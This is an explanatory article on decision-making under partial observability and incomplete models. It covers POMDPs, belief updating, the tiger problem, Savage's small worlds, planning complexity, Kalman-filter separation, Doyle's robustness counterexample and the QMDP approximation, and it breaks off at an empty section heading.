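# Partial observability and incomplete state representation in human and artificial decision-making

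## What does it mean to decide on a partial picture?

Partial observability means having to act without seeing everything that affects the outcome, as when a doctor works from symptoms or a robot's camera cannot see around corners. In incomplete state representation, the decision maker's own description of the situation leaves out something that matters, so they never consider its value. Both problems can lead to a bad choice because a fact is missing, and people easily confuse them. Operations research (the mathematics of running factories, stores and fleets) and artificial intelligence have a mature theory of how decision makers should act when there is a quantity they know about but cannot observe. The theory for quantities that nobody has thought of is much less developed.

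### A machine that looks the same either way

A machine that stamps metal parts is either sound or worn, and each week its manager either runs it or spends the week repairing it. A week of running earns 10 if the machine is sound and 4 if it is worn, because the customer later rejects more of a worn machine's parts. A week of repair earns nothing. A sound machine has a one-in-ten chance of being worn by the following week. A worn machine stays worn until it is repaired, and after a repair it has the same one-in-ten chance of starting the next week worn. The figures are illustrative, but the structure comes from Monahan's *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (1982), which used a two-state machine of this kind to compare the maintenance models of the time.

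The machine's condition is the *state*, which means everything about the present situation that affects what happens next and what each action is worth. Running and repairing are the *actions*, and the weekly earnings are the *rewards*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on what the manager knows. The *value* of a state is the total reward she can expect if she starts in that state and follows a given policy.

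Suppose first that a gauge shows the machine's condition every week. This is a full-information setting, and its standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). In the form that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave it, an MDP has these parts:

- the states: sound and worn
- the actions: run and repair
- the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action (run a sound machine, and it is still sound next week with probability 0.9)
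- the rewards for each action in each state: 10, 4 or 0
- the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each week of waiting, here 0.9

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and the reward, so knowing about earlier weeks would not improve the prediction. If old machines wore out faster than new ones, the state would have to include the machine's age.

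The value V of a state s under a policy π then obeys an equation that refers to itself:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

Here R is the reward, T is the transition probability, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A state's value is this week's reward plus the discounted average value of next week's possible states. Under the policy "run when sound, repair when worn", a sound machine is worth 10 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V(sound) + 0.1 × V(worn)), and a worn one is worth the same expression without the 10. The solution is 91 for a sound machine and 81 for a worn one. Running a worn machine for one more week before repairing it would bring 4 + 0.9 × 81, or about 77, which is less than 81, so immediate repair is better. If the manager never repairs the same machine, it is worth only about 72 when sound and 40 when worn, because a state's value depends on the policy the manager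 follows from then on.

Now take the gauge away, and let the customer settle the bill so late that the earnings give no hint either. The manager no longer receives the state. She receives an *observation*, which is whatever reaches a decision maker through senses, instruments, records or messages. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) keeps all the parts of the MDP and adds two:

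- the observations: each week the manager sees a machine that looks normal, and if she may also open the casing (a third action, inspect), the possible observations include "wear found" and "no wear found"
- the observation probabilities, which give the chance of each observation for every action and the state it leads to

The machine looks normal with probability 1 whether it is sound or worn, so its appearance carries no information about its state. An inspector who misses one worn machine in five will report "no wear found" with probability 0.2 when the machine is worn, so the inspector's report is evidence about the state but does not establish it with certainty.

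The same structure applies in many fields. Monahan describes a firm whose costs are either under control or not, where an investigation takes the place of the repair. He also describes a teacher whose pupil either has or has not learnt an item, though the pupil's answers may not show which.

### Hidden, forgotten and omitted variables

The manager without a gauge knows that she can't see the machine's condition. Her model includes the condition as a variable, with its possible values and the odds with which it changes. This makes it a *hidden variable*, which she can handle with probability alone. If the machine was certainly sound at the start, the chance that it is still sound after four weeks of running is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Her probabilities for the possible states, given everything seen and done so far, form a belief state. With these odds and no inspections available, her best plan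 is to repair the machine every eighth week. From a sound start, that plan is worth about 78, compared with 91 with the gauge, so she should pay at most about 13 for a gauge.

Suppose instead that the workshop keeps no log, and whoever is on duty does not know when the machine was last repaired. Every week now looks the same, and the best fixed rule is to run the machine and never repair it, which is worth about 72. Rolling a twenty-sided die each week and repairing on a one raises that to about 73. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the general point with a robot in an office building. If the robot ignores its past, it must do the same thing at every junction that looks the same. Some randomness helps a little, but to act well it needs a memory of what it has done and seen. Merging states has the same effect as forgetting. A clerk who files both "repaired last week" and "repaired seven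 weeks ago" under "running" loses the distinction that the eight-week plan depends on. (Treating different states as one is called state aliasing.) A *forgotten or merged variable* differs from a hidden one because the information did reach the decision maker, so a logbook or a finer set of headings can restore it without a new instrument.

An *omitted variable* is one that the model does not contain at all. Suppose the supplier switches to a harder steel, which raises the chance of wear each week from one in ten to four in ten. The manager's model does not include the type of steel, so after four weeks she still puts the chance that the machine is sound at 0.66, when the true figure is about 0.13.

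More evidence may not help her. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, only shifts probability between the possibilities already on her list, "sound" and "worn". If she orders an inspection and the inspector finds wear, she correctly concludes that the machine is worn and repairs it. Next month the same thing happens. The odds of wear are a given in her model, so within it the tenth early failure is bad luck, just like the first. This assumption is part of the definition of a POMDP, in which, as Monahan notes, the decision maker is assumed to know every element of the process except the current state.

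The manager could partly solve this problem by admitting that she is unsure of the wear rate, listing several possible rates, and using the inspections to judge which one fits. Monahan points to a separate body of work on Bayesian control that does this. She would not even need to know about the steel, provided she had allowed for a wear rate that can change. But she would then have added the wear rate to the model as another hidden variable, and probability can handle it only because someone added it. If the new steel had left the machine alone but made the parts crack a year later in the customer's hands, a flexible wear rate would not have helped. Reserving some probability for "something else" also does little, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of each observation if "something else" were true, and choosing an action requires the rewards in that case. Nobody can supply either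 number without specifying what "something else" is.

### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage faced this problem while building the theory of rational choice that most economists still use. In that theory, a person assigns probabilities to the states of the world and picks the act with the highest expected utility. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972, first published in 1954) defined a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and can break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. There are two states, one in which the sixth egg is good and one in which it is rotten.

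Savage then raised the objection that the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. His answer was to double the list of states from two to four by pairing each condition of the egg with each answer to that question. He thought this method would work in every case, though he allowed that a thorough analysis might not be trivial. The manager handled the wear rate in the same way, and the method has the same limit here, since it covers only the doubts that the cook can put into words.

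Savage pointed out that a person who tried to account for everything in a decision would have to list every possible state of the universe and choose a single plan for the rest of life. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People therefore divide the *grand world* into *small worlds* and decide within those. Savage could give no rule for choosing these small worlds and thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

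In Savage's account, a small world is derived from a larger one by ignoring some distinctions between states, not by removing states. If one egg in a dozen is brown and each egg may be good or rotten, the dozen has 4,096 states. The world of the brown egg alone has two states, each standing for 2,048 states of the dozen, so it describes the eggs in less detail but not falsely.

A coarse picture can still mislead, because what looks like a definite consequence in Savage's small world is really a gamble in the larger "grand world". His character Jones, choosing between a sedan and a convertible, seems to be comparing two sure pleasures, but the worth of the convertible depends on whether he gets his holiday in a warm place. Suppose Jones thinks a rainy and a sunny summer equally likely, and a convertible is worth 1 to him in the rain and 3 in the sun. If he is offered bets on the weather with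 a convertible as the prize, he will bet as if the chance of rain were 1/4 (0.5 × 1, divided by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3), although he believes it is 1/2, because the prize is worth less to him in the rain. His choices can be consistent with one another and still express the wrong probabilities. Savage called a small world that passes every test of consistency a pseudo-microcosm, and one whose probabilities also agree with those of the grand world a microcosm. He thought people were unlikely to be misled by the difference, but he admitted that he had found no practical way to check for it without appealing to the grand world, which the small world was meant to avoid. A model's coherence is therefore weak evidence that it includes enough detail.

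How far Savage's theory applies beyond small worlds is still disputed. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that economists now apply it everywhere, and he reads Savage as having ruled that out. (Savage actually called it ridiculous to plan a whole life at once, which is a close but different claim.) Binmore's argument concerns how people reach consistent beliefs. Savage expected them to start from gut feelings, work out what they would believe after each piece of news that might arrive, and adjust until all their beliefs were consistent. Somebody who has done that has no reason to change her mind later except by Bayes' rule. Somebody whose world is too large for the exercise may meet an event whose implications she never worked through, and Binmore thinks it would be foolish of her not to think again. She might then reverse her view of which of two possibilities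 is likelier, and there is no special reason for that change to follow Bayes' rule. This seems right, but it leaves open what she should do instead, and Binmore concedes that there is no formal model of how she should divide her limited thinking time.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) makes a similar distinction. In a small world, the structure of the situation is fully known, while in a large world, the learner has not anticipated every aspect that might be relevant. By that standard, every POMDP is a small world, even if the agent's observations are very poor.

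### From control theory to artificial intelligence

The mathematics of hidden variables developed largely apart from Savage's worry. Several researchers share credit for the POMDP, though histories often begin with Åström's 1965 paper, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, which followed his 1964 report for IBM's Nordic Laboratory under nearly the same title. Monahan names Shiryaev and Dynkin as the first to study the control of random processes with incomplete state information, and credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP. Striebel proved for a wide class of control problems that the probabilities of the possible states contain all the information needed to make a decision. At about the same time, Åström and Aoki set out versions of the problem with a fixed end date.

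Sondik later gave the first workable methods for computing the answers, in a thesis and then in several papers. One of these papers, *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), written with Smallwood, also used a machine in need of maintenance as its example.

Artificial intelligence researchers came to the subject through planning. Most planning programs of the early 1990s assumed a known starting point and actions with certain effects, so a plan could be a list of steps. Some later systems allowed for uncertain effects, and a few also allowed for imperfect observation. In 1998, Kaelbling and colleagues applied the operations-research methods to planning and replaced the list of steps with a rule, or policy, that covers whatever may happen. Their method starts from "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves. They left aside the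 question of where such a model comes from and pointed to Chrisman and McCallum, who were trying to get programs to learn a model and a policy together, with enough distinctions in the model to support good behaviour and no irrelevant ones.

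## How should one act when one knows what is hidden?

The workshop manager without a gauge can still keep a belief state and choose the action with the best expected outcome under it. Although the belief state is easy to compute, finding the best action can be so hard that much of the research on POMDPs is about how to avoid the full calculation.

### Updating a belief

Write b(s) for the probability that the manager gives to state s. She takes an action a, receives an observation o, and wants the probability b′(s′) of each state s′ that the machine may now be in. Bayes' rule gives

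b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) × Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

In a POMDP the observation depends only on the action and the state it leads to, so the first factor is the observation probability O(s′, a, o). The chance of arriving in s′ is an average over the states she may have started from, weighted by her old belief. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore write the update as

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

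The sum gives the predicted probability of each state before the new observation. The factor O then puts more weight on states that make the observation likely and less on the others, and the denominator scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a repair left the machine sound and the manager has run it for four weeks since, so her forecast is again 0.66 for sound and 0.34 for worn. Her inspector then opens the casing and finds no wear. Assume he misses one worn machine in five and never reports wear on a sound one. The weights are then 0.66 × 1 for sound and 0.34 × 0.2 for worn. Scaled to sum to 1, they give a probability of about 0.91 that the machine is sound, roughly the same as one week after the repair.

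Failing to see something can be informative. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. The robot starts with a probability of one third for each square that is not the goal. When it tries to move east, it goes west instead one time in ten. If it tries to move east and does not see the goal, that makes it less likely that it started in the second square, since from there it would probably have reached the goal. After two such moves, it assigns a probability of 0.74 to being in the last square, at the eastern wall. Moving can also make beliefs less certain. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes a robot in a circular corridor with three identical doors. After seeing two doors the right distance apart, the robot is almost certain where it is. After one more move it is uncertain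 again, because its steps vary in length and it sees only plain wall, which it could see from most of the corridor.

The update uses only the old belief, the action and the observation. Two managers with different histories but the same belief will therefore agree on the probability of every future event under any plan, and will keep agreeing if they then see the same things. Neither would gain anything by looking up the full record, so the belief is what statisticians call a *sufficient statistic*. This allows the POMDP to be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action in this MDP is its average reward over the possible states, Σ b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues remark that the agent then appears to earn rewards merely for believing that it is in a good state. They can accept this because they assume a correct model, under which the beliefs match the true odds.

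If the manager wrote down only her best guess, "probably sound", she would lose the difference between a probability of 0.51 and one of 0.99, and she needs that difference to decide whether to repair.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the use of beliefs with a small game. A player stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The player can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time.

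If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, opening one is worth (10 − 100)/2, or −45, on average. After hearing the tiger once on the left, she believes it is there with probability 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5. If she hears it on the left again, the probability rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. Hearing it once on each side cancels out, so her belief depends only on how many more times she has heard it on one side than on the other.

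| Lead of one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Worth of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

Suppose the game ends when she opens a door. The first hearing is clearly worthwhile, since it raises her expected payoff by 38.5 and listening subtracts only 1. The case for a second is less obvious, because it would be worth nothing if she had to open a door straight after it. With probability 0.745 it would agree with the first and leave her at +6.7, and otherwise it would put her back at −45. The average is −6.5, the same as her expected payoff after one hearing. Information has no value to her if it cannot change what she does, and here she would open the same door either way, since after a disagreement the other door is no better.

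If she can keep listening, however, she no longer has to gamble at even odds when the hearings conflict. When one side leads by one, listening until one side leads by two is worth about +5.0, after subtracting the penalty for the further hearings. The value of an observation therefore depends on what she can still do afterwards, which is why Kaelbling and colleagues describe good behaviour in a POMDP as involving something like a value-of-information calculation, "only more complex".

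In this one-off game, the player should wait for a lead of three, which is worth about 5.2 from even odds, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two. In the original version, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. Every extra turn of listening therefore also delays the next prize, and the best long-run plan is to stop at a lead of two. If the player's hearing is right only 65% of the time, she should wait for a lead of five.

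The best plan also depends on how many turns are left. With one turn left, she should open a door only if she is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, because listening reduces her reward by just 1. With two turns left, she should always listen first, however sure she is, because opening a door would move the tiger and she would have no idea where it was on her last turn.

### Why free information cannot hurt

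Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left, and suppose again that the player has one turn left. Opening the right-hand door is worth 110p − 100, opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110p, and listening is worth −1. Plotted against p, these values are three straight lines, and the best she can do at each p is the highest of them. That best value falls steadily from 10 at either end, where she is certain, to −1 at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and it is −1 everywhere between those two points.

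A longer plan specifies what to do now and what to do after each possible series of observations, up to the last turn. Its value at a belief is the average of its values in the separate states, weighted by the belief, so its graph is again a straight line (or, with more than two states, a flat surface). The optimal value is the highest of these lines at each belief. Its graph can therefore only bend upwards, which makes it a *convex* function of the belief. In the tiger problem with two turns left, the optimal value has five straight pieces.

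This shape explains why knowing more helps. Before the player listens, her belief is the average of the beliefs she may hold afterwards. If she starts at even odds, she will move to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability. On a convex curve, the average height of two points is at least the height of the curve midway between them. So if listening carried no penalty, it could not lower her expected reward.

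The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967. Let U(a | o) be the expected utility of action a after observation o. Then

max over a of Σ Pr(o) U(a | o) ≤ Σ Pr(o) × (max over a of U(a | o))

The decision maker picks one action without looking on the left-hand side, while on the right-hand side she looks first and then picks the best action for what she saw. The right-hand side cannot be smaller, because she could always ignore the observation and take the action she would have taken without it. The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever she sees. This was true of the tiger player's second hearing when she had to open a door immediately afterwards.

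David Blackwell had earlier found that one source of information is better than another for every decision maker, whatever is at stake, exactly when adding noise to the better source can imitate the worse one. A listener who is right 85% of the time can imitate one who is right 65% of the time by reversing two of every seven reports at random, so nobody should prefer the less accurate listener at the same price.

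The theorem has several conditions:

- The information costs nothing, in money or in time.
- Looking does not change the state or how other people behave.
- The decision maker revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes the action that is best by her new beliefs.
- Her model is right. The proof averages over her own probabilities, so it tells her about real results only if those probabilities match the world. (With a wrong model, more information can make her decisions worse.)

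Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. The first sound the player hears indicates the wrong side 15% of the time, so a player who acts on it will sometimes meet the tiger.

In practice, gathering information usually has drawbacks. Most actions in a POMDP both change the world and reveal something about it, and the model makes no distinction between the two kinds of effect. Kaelbling and colleagues describe one robot that stops to ask for directions and arrives late, and another that drives on and learns by crashing that it was in a dead end. The theorem does not determine what either robot should do, because each must weigh the information it gains against the delay or the crash.

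### What an exact answer costs

Updating the tiger player's belief takes only a few multiplications, but finding her best plan means comparing all the possible plans. There are three plans for one turn, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Nearly all are useless (only five of the 27 two-turn plans are best at any belief), so solvers discard the bad ones as they go, though finding them also takes computation. Kaelbling and colleagues proposed what was then one of the faster exact methods, and it still became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

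Another approach is to put a grid over the possible beliefs and find the best action at each grid point. If the probabilities are spaced a tenth apart, a problem with two states has 11 grid points, and one with 21 states has about 30 million.

There are good reasons to think that no algorithm will remove this difficulty in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the state is only partly observable. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size and no limit on time. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need exponential time, but they are even less likely than NP-complete problems to have a fast solution. When the state is fully observable, known methods find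 the best policy in polynomial time.

The best policy may also be too long to write down in practice. The same work showed that, under a standard complexity assumption, not every such problem has a best policy with a description of polynomial size. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers the problem of finding the best policy among those short enough to write down. This problem is easier in theory, but no polynomial-time method for solving it is known.

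Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that, with no fixed end date, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP with discounted rewards whether some policy achieves at least a given value. The result concerns exact thresholds. Approximate planning is still possible because discounting makes the distant future nearly irrelevant. In the workshop, where a week earns at most 10 and γ is 0.9, everything after week 100 is worth less than 0.003 today. A planner who can tolerate an error of that size needs to look only 100 weeks ahead, though she still faces the PSPACE-complete problem of planning with a fixed end date.

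### When observations are good enough

These results concern the worst cases, which may be unusual. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) noticed that the simpler of the two constructions behind the 1987 result gives the decision maker no information about the hidden state. They asked how much easier planning becomes if every observation is at least somewhat informative.

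Their condition, *observability*, compares pairs of beliefs. Any two beliefs b and b′ must lead to predictions about the next observation that differ by at least a fixed fraction γ of the difference between the beliefs (here γ is a measure of the sensor, not the discount factor):

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Listening for the tiger has γ = 0.7. The manager's machine, which looks normal whatever its condition, has γ = 0.

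Under this condition, the effect of the starting belief fades exponentially fast, so a planner can start from a wrong belief, update it with recent observations, and end up close to the right one. Golowich and colleagues used this to find a nearly optimal policy in *quasipolynomial* time, which means the number of steps grows roughly like n raised to the power log n. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. They also showed that no polynomial-time method exists even for these easier problems if a widely held assumption about the hardness of logic puzzles is true.

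Neither number is practical. If γ is 1/2, the bound on the error shrinks by only one sixteenth per step. For 100 states, it takes about 143 steps to bring the bound below 0.01, and no computer could list every possible history of that length. Beliefs may settle much faster in a particular problem, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem is more useful as a guide to design, because it requires only better sensors, which a designer can often buy, and places no condition on how the state changes, which she often cannot control.

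γ can be 0 even when every pair of states looks different. A sensor might view a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square and report either the colour or the shape, at random. Any two of these objects produce different reports on average. But someone who thinks the object is equally likely to be a red circle or a blue square expects exactly the same reports as someone who thinks it is equally likely to be a red square or a blue circle, so γ is 0. Golowich and colleagues proved that planning can remain very hard when the only guarantee is that each pair of states looks different.

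*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a weaker condition that does suffice. A sensor is *ρ-decodable* if someone who sees only its latest reading can guess the state correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. The coloured shapes meet this condition with ρ = 1/2, because someone who hears "red" can pick one of the two red objects at random. In any run of seven such guesses, the probability that at least one is right is above 99%. If the planner knew when the last correct guess occurred, she could ignore everything before it. She doesn't know, so she keeps a probability for each possible time and uses this compact record in place of the whole history.

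Unlike observability, decodability can hold when there are fewer possible observations than states. A computer can also check it quickly, whereas finding the best γ for a given sensor is NP-hard. Decodability is less demanding than its name suggests. The appearance of the manager's machine gives her no information about its condition, but a coin toss would identify the condition half the time, so the machine is still decodable with ρ = 1/2. Decodability limits how many states a planner can confuse with one another, and with only two states planning is manageable anyway.

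All of this assumes that the planner knows the model. Having to learn the model adds a difficulty, which a combination lock illustrates. A six-digit lock that gives no sign until the whole code is right has a million codes to try, and every extra digit multiplies the work by ten. Sixty tries are enough if the lock clicks at each correct digit. In the worst case, learning a POMDP is like opening the silent lock, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of steps. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) showed that a polynomial number is enough for "weakly revealing" POMDPs, which exclude problems with extremely uninformative observations. Its method looks for models that fit the data well and acts on the most optimistic of them. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) proves that learning in this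 class still needs a substantial number of trials.

A learner that needs few trials may still need a lot of computation, because it must also plan with the model it has learnt. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) addresses the number of trials and the computation together, and again relies on the fact that a short recent history is nearly as good as the full one.

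### What approximate solvers do

People who need a working controller usually give up the guarantee of an optimal plan. The crudest shortcuts, which Spaan reviews, solve the easier MDP as if the state were visible, then apply the solution to the belief. One acts as if the most likely state were the true one. Another averages over the belief but plans as if the state will be revealed after the next action, so it never chooses an action just to gain information.

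*Point-based* solvers leave the problem unchanged but work on only part of it. The tiger player's belief could be any number between 0 and 1, but a player who starts at even odds and follows the best long-run plan only ever holds five beliefs: 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. In many larger problems, too, the beliefs an agent can reach fill only a small part of the space. A point-based solver samples these beliefs, for instance by simulating the agent, and improves the plan only there. For each sampled belief, it finds the best action and keeps the whole straight line that belongs to it, so the plan also covers nearby beliefs.

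The methods differ mainly in how they choose the sample. Perseus improves a random part of the sample in each round without letting the value of any sampled belief get worse. HSVI keeps an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value and uses them to search where more work is likely to help. SARSOP tries to sample only beliefs that a good policy would reach. How well the plan works for beliefs outside the sample depends on the problem and on the sample, and Spaan presents good performance on those beliefs as an assumption that may fail.

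Other solvers drop beliefs and search for a good controller with a small memory. This loses nothing in the tiger problem, where the best long-run plan only needs to track how many more times the tiger has been heard on one side than on the other. In general, though, the search can get stuck on a policy that no small change improves.

Anderson and Montúfar (2026), in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs*, partly explain why hidden states complicate the choice of a policy with no memory. Each policy has a value for each starting state, and together these values can be plotted as a point. If the agent sees the state, the points for all policies fill a region with straight edges, and one policy is best from every starting state. If the agent can't see the state, changing its response to one observation changes what it does in several states, and the region can have curved edges and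 several separate peaks. The best policy also depends on where the agent is likely to start, because the compromise between states that look alike depends on how often each occurs.

To see how much this matters, they generated random problems with 4 to 12 states and improved a policy step by step from 50 random starting points in each. Depending on problem size, 10% to 37% of runs ended with a clearly worse policy than the best run, compared with at most 5% when the agent could see the state. In a second experiment, the share of cases with more than one peak rose from 64% with 8 states to 86% with 24.

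They then let the agent remember one or two past observations. Remembering two reduced the gap between the best and worst runs in three of the four settings but roughly doubled it in the fourth, and results varied widely from problem to problem. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because, even without memory, the gaps were much smaller than in the main experiment. For one type of problem, the average gap without memory was about 1, compared with about 19 in the main experiment.

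None of this applies to a planner who tracks the full belief, a case Anderson and Montúfar leave open. For that planner, a single policy is best from every starting belief, but it is hard to compute. Someone training a controller with little or no memory should run the training from several starting points, because a single run may stop at a local optimum that is worse than the best one.

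## How does acting on instruments differ from seeing the whole state?

Tracking a full belief and planning with it is often too slow, so many engineers work out what they would do if they could see the state, then apply that answer to the state their instruments indicate. This gives the best possible controller for one large family of problems. For others, it gives a controller that never gathers more information before acting, or one that loses control because a motor is 1% stronger than expected.

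### Estimate first, then act

The shortcut works best in *linear control*, the branch of engineering that keeps aircraft level and tanks at a set temperature. Its standard problem assumes that the state changes in proportion to its current value and to the control signal, plus random disturbances. The instruments measure weighted sums of the state variables, with added noise that follows a bell curve. The penalty rises with the square of the distance from the target and the square of the control effort.

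The solution has two parts. A *Kalman filter* keeps a running estimate of the state. It predicts the state from the previous estimate and the latest control signal, then corrects the prediction in proportion to the difference between the new measurement and the predicted one. A *regulator* multiplies the state by fixed numbers, called gains, to produce the control signal. The engineer calculates those gains as if she could see the state. According to the *separation principle*, feeding the filter's estimate to this regulator gives the optimal controller for the whole problem. The engineer can therefore design the filter without considering the cost function, and the regulator without considering the sensor noise.

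The tiger player could not have used this method, because her best action depended on how sure she was. To see why the engineer's does not, suppose a temperature is off target by an unknown amount x. Her estimate of x is x̂, with variance V, and she applies a correction u. The expected squared error is

E[(x + u)²] = (x̂ + u)² + V

The correction has no effect on V, so the best choice is u = −x̂ whether V is small or large. Penalizing effort would make the best correction smaller but would not make it depend on V. In the linear problem, her control signals also don't change how V evolves, so she never has a reason to act just to gain information. The tiger player, by contrast, faced lopsided losses and reduced her uncertainty by listening.

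The principle guarantees the lowest average cost when the model is right, but it gives no limit on how wrong the model can be before the controller fails.

### Doyle's counterexample

Engineers measure a controller's tolerance for such errors by its *stability margins*. The gain margin is how far the real effect of the control signal can differ from its assumed effect before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin is how far the response can lag before that happens, in degrees of a cycle. A regulator of this kind that sees the full state and sends one control signal always has a phase margin of at least 60°, a sixth of a cycle. The system also stays stable if the real effect of the signal falls to half the assumed effect (a margin of 6 decibels) or rises without limit.

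In 1978, the control engineer John Doyle showed that no such guarantee survives when the regulator works through a Kalman filter. His example has two quantities, both of which grow if left alone:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + disturbance

x₂′ = x₂ + m × u + disturbance

The prime means the rate of change, and u is the control signal. The number m is the real effect of the signal divided by the assumed effect, so m = 1 if the model is right. The instruments measure only x₁, with noise. Two further numbers describe the controller: f is the strength with which the regulator responds to the estimated state, and d is the strength with which the filter corrects itself after a measurement. The system can be stable only if

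d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

With d = f = 10, the first condition becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, so m must be above 0.92. The second becomes 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so m must be below 1.01. A motor 1% stronger than the model assumes therefore makes the system unstable. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the complete test raises the lower limit to about 0.93. If the same regulator could measure both quantities, the system would be stable for every m above 0.2.

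Less forceful settings help only a little, because d and f are always greater than 4 in this example, which keeps the upper limit on m below 1 + 1/16, or about 1.06. More forceful settings make the limit much stricter. With d = f = 10,000, m is too large if it exceeds 1 by even one part in a hundred million.

The weakness arises because the filter predicts the state using an assumed effect for each control signal. If the motor is stronger than assumed, the state moves further than predicted, and the filter treats the difference as a disturbance. The regulator then responds to a wrong estimate, and its next signal adds to the error. In the terms used earlier, the motor's true strength is an omitted variable, and the filter keeps its assumed value whatever the measurements are.

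Doyle noted that the margins shrink when the engineer penalizes control effort less or assumes larger disturbances, two adjustments that many engineers then used to make their designs less sensitive. He concluded that designers have to test the margins of each controller. He also suggested improving the margins by adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. In his example, if the engineer assumes a very large disturbance that enters only where the control signal does, the margins return almost to those of the full-state regulator. So the counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't mean that every controller with a filter is fragile.

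### Planning as if the state will soon be visible

Outside linear control, the separation principle usually fails, but people still plan with full-information values because they are so much easier to compute. The best-known method of this kind is *QMDP*, the shortcut mentioned earlier that plans as if the state will become visible after the next action. It goes back to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, and gives each action the score

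score(b, a) = Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

Here b is the current belief, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally while seeing the whole state. The planner takes the action with the highest score.

Under QMDP, running the machine is worth 91 if it is sound and about 77 if it is worn, while repairing it is worth 81 either way. The manager without a gauge therefore runs it until the chance that it is sound falls below 0.29, which means repairing every twelfth week. Her best plan was to repair every eighth week. She waits too long because the calculation assumes that she will see the machine's condition next week, so running a worn machine seems to waste one week at most. The loss is small here, since the twelve-week plan is worth about 77 and the best plan about 78, but QMDP values the machine at 91, as though she had the gauge.

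QMDP never underestimates what the decision maker can achieve, because it assumes she will get free information, which by Good's theorem cannot lower her expected reward. In this example, she won't get it. If the manager could hire an inspector while the machine was running, QMDP would score that as the value of running minus his fee, so a manager following QMDP would never hire him.

QMDP can choose to gather information. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, use the tiger problem to argue that it never does, but their own figures contradict this. In their version, the safe door is worth 100, the tiger's door is worth 0 and listening subtracts 1. At even odds, opening a door scores 50. Listening scores 99, because the formula assumes that the player will know where the tiger is on her next turn. QMDP therefore listens, though it would give the same score to any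 other harmless action that subtracted 1.

In the one-off tiger game described earlier, where the player hears correctly 85% of the time, QMDP finds the best plan, although it values the game at 9 when the true value is about 5.2. Listening always scores 9, and opening a door scores more than 9 only once the player has heard the tiger on one side at least three more times than on the other. If the player is given a fourth action, waiting a turn without penalty and learning nothing, that action scores 10. Listening still scores 9, and opening a door scores less than 10 unless the player is certain where the tiger is, so a player who follows QMDP will wait forever.

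The fault therefore appears when looking carries a larger penalty than some other harmless action. Arora and colleagues give a second example, in which a drone searches nine squares for a car. Each move loses 1 point, while climbing to see all nine squares loses 2. QMDP treats the car's position as known after any action, so the drone always makes the 1-point move and never climbs.

One way to correct this is to calculate what observations are worth. In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg build this calculation into a planner that searches possible futures, so it can adapt its effort to how much the observations matter.

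### Copying a teacher that sees more

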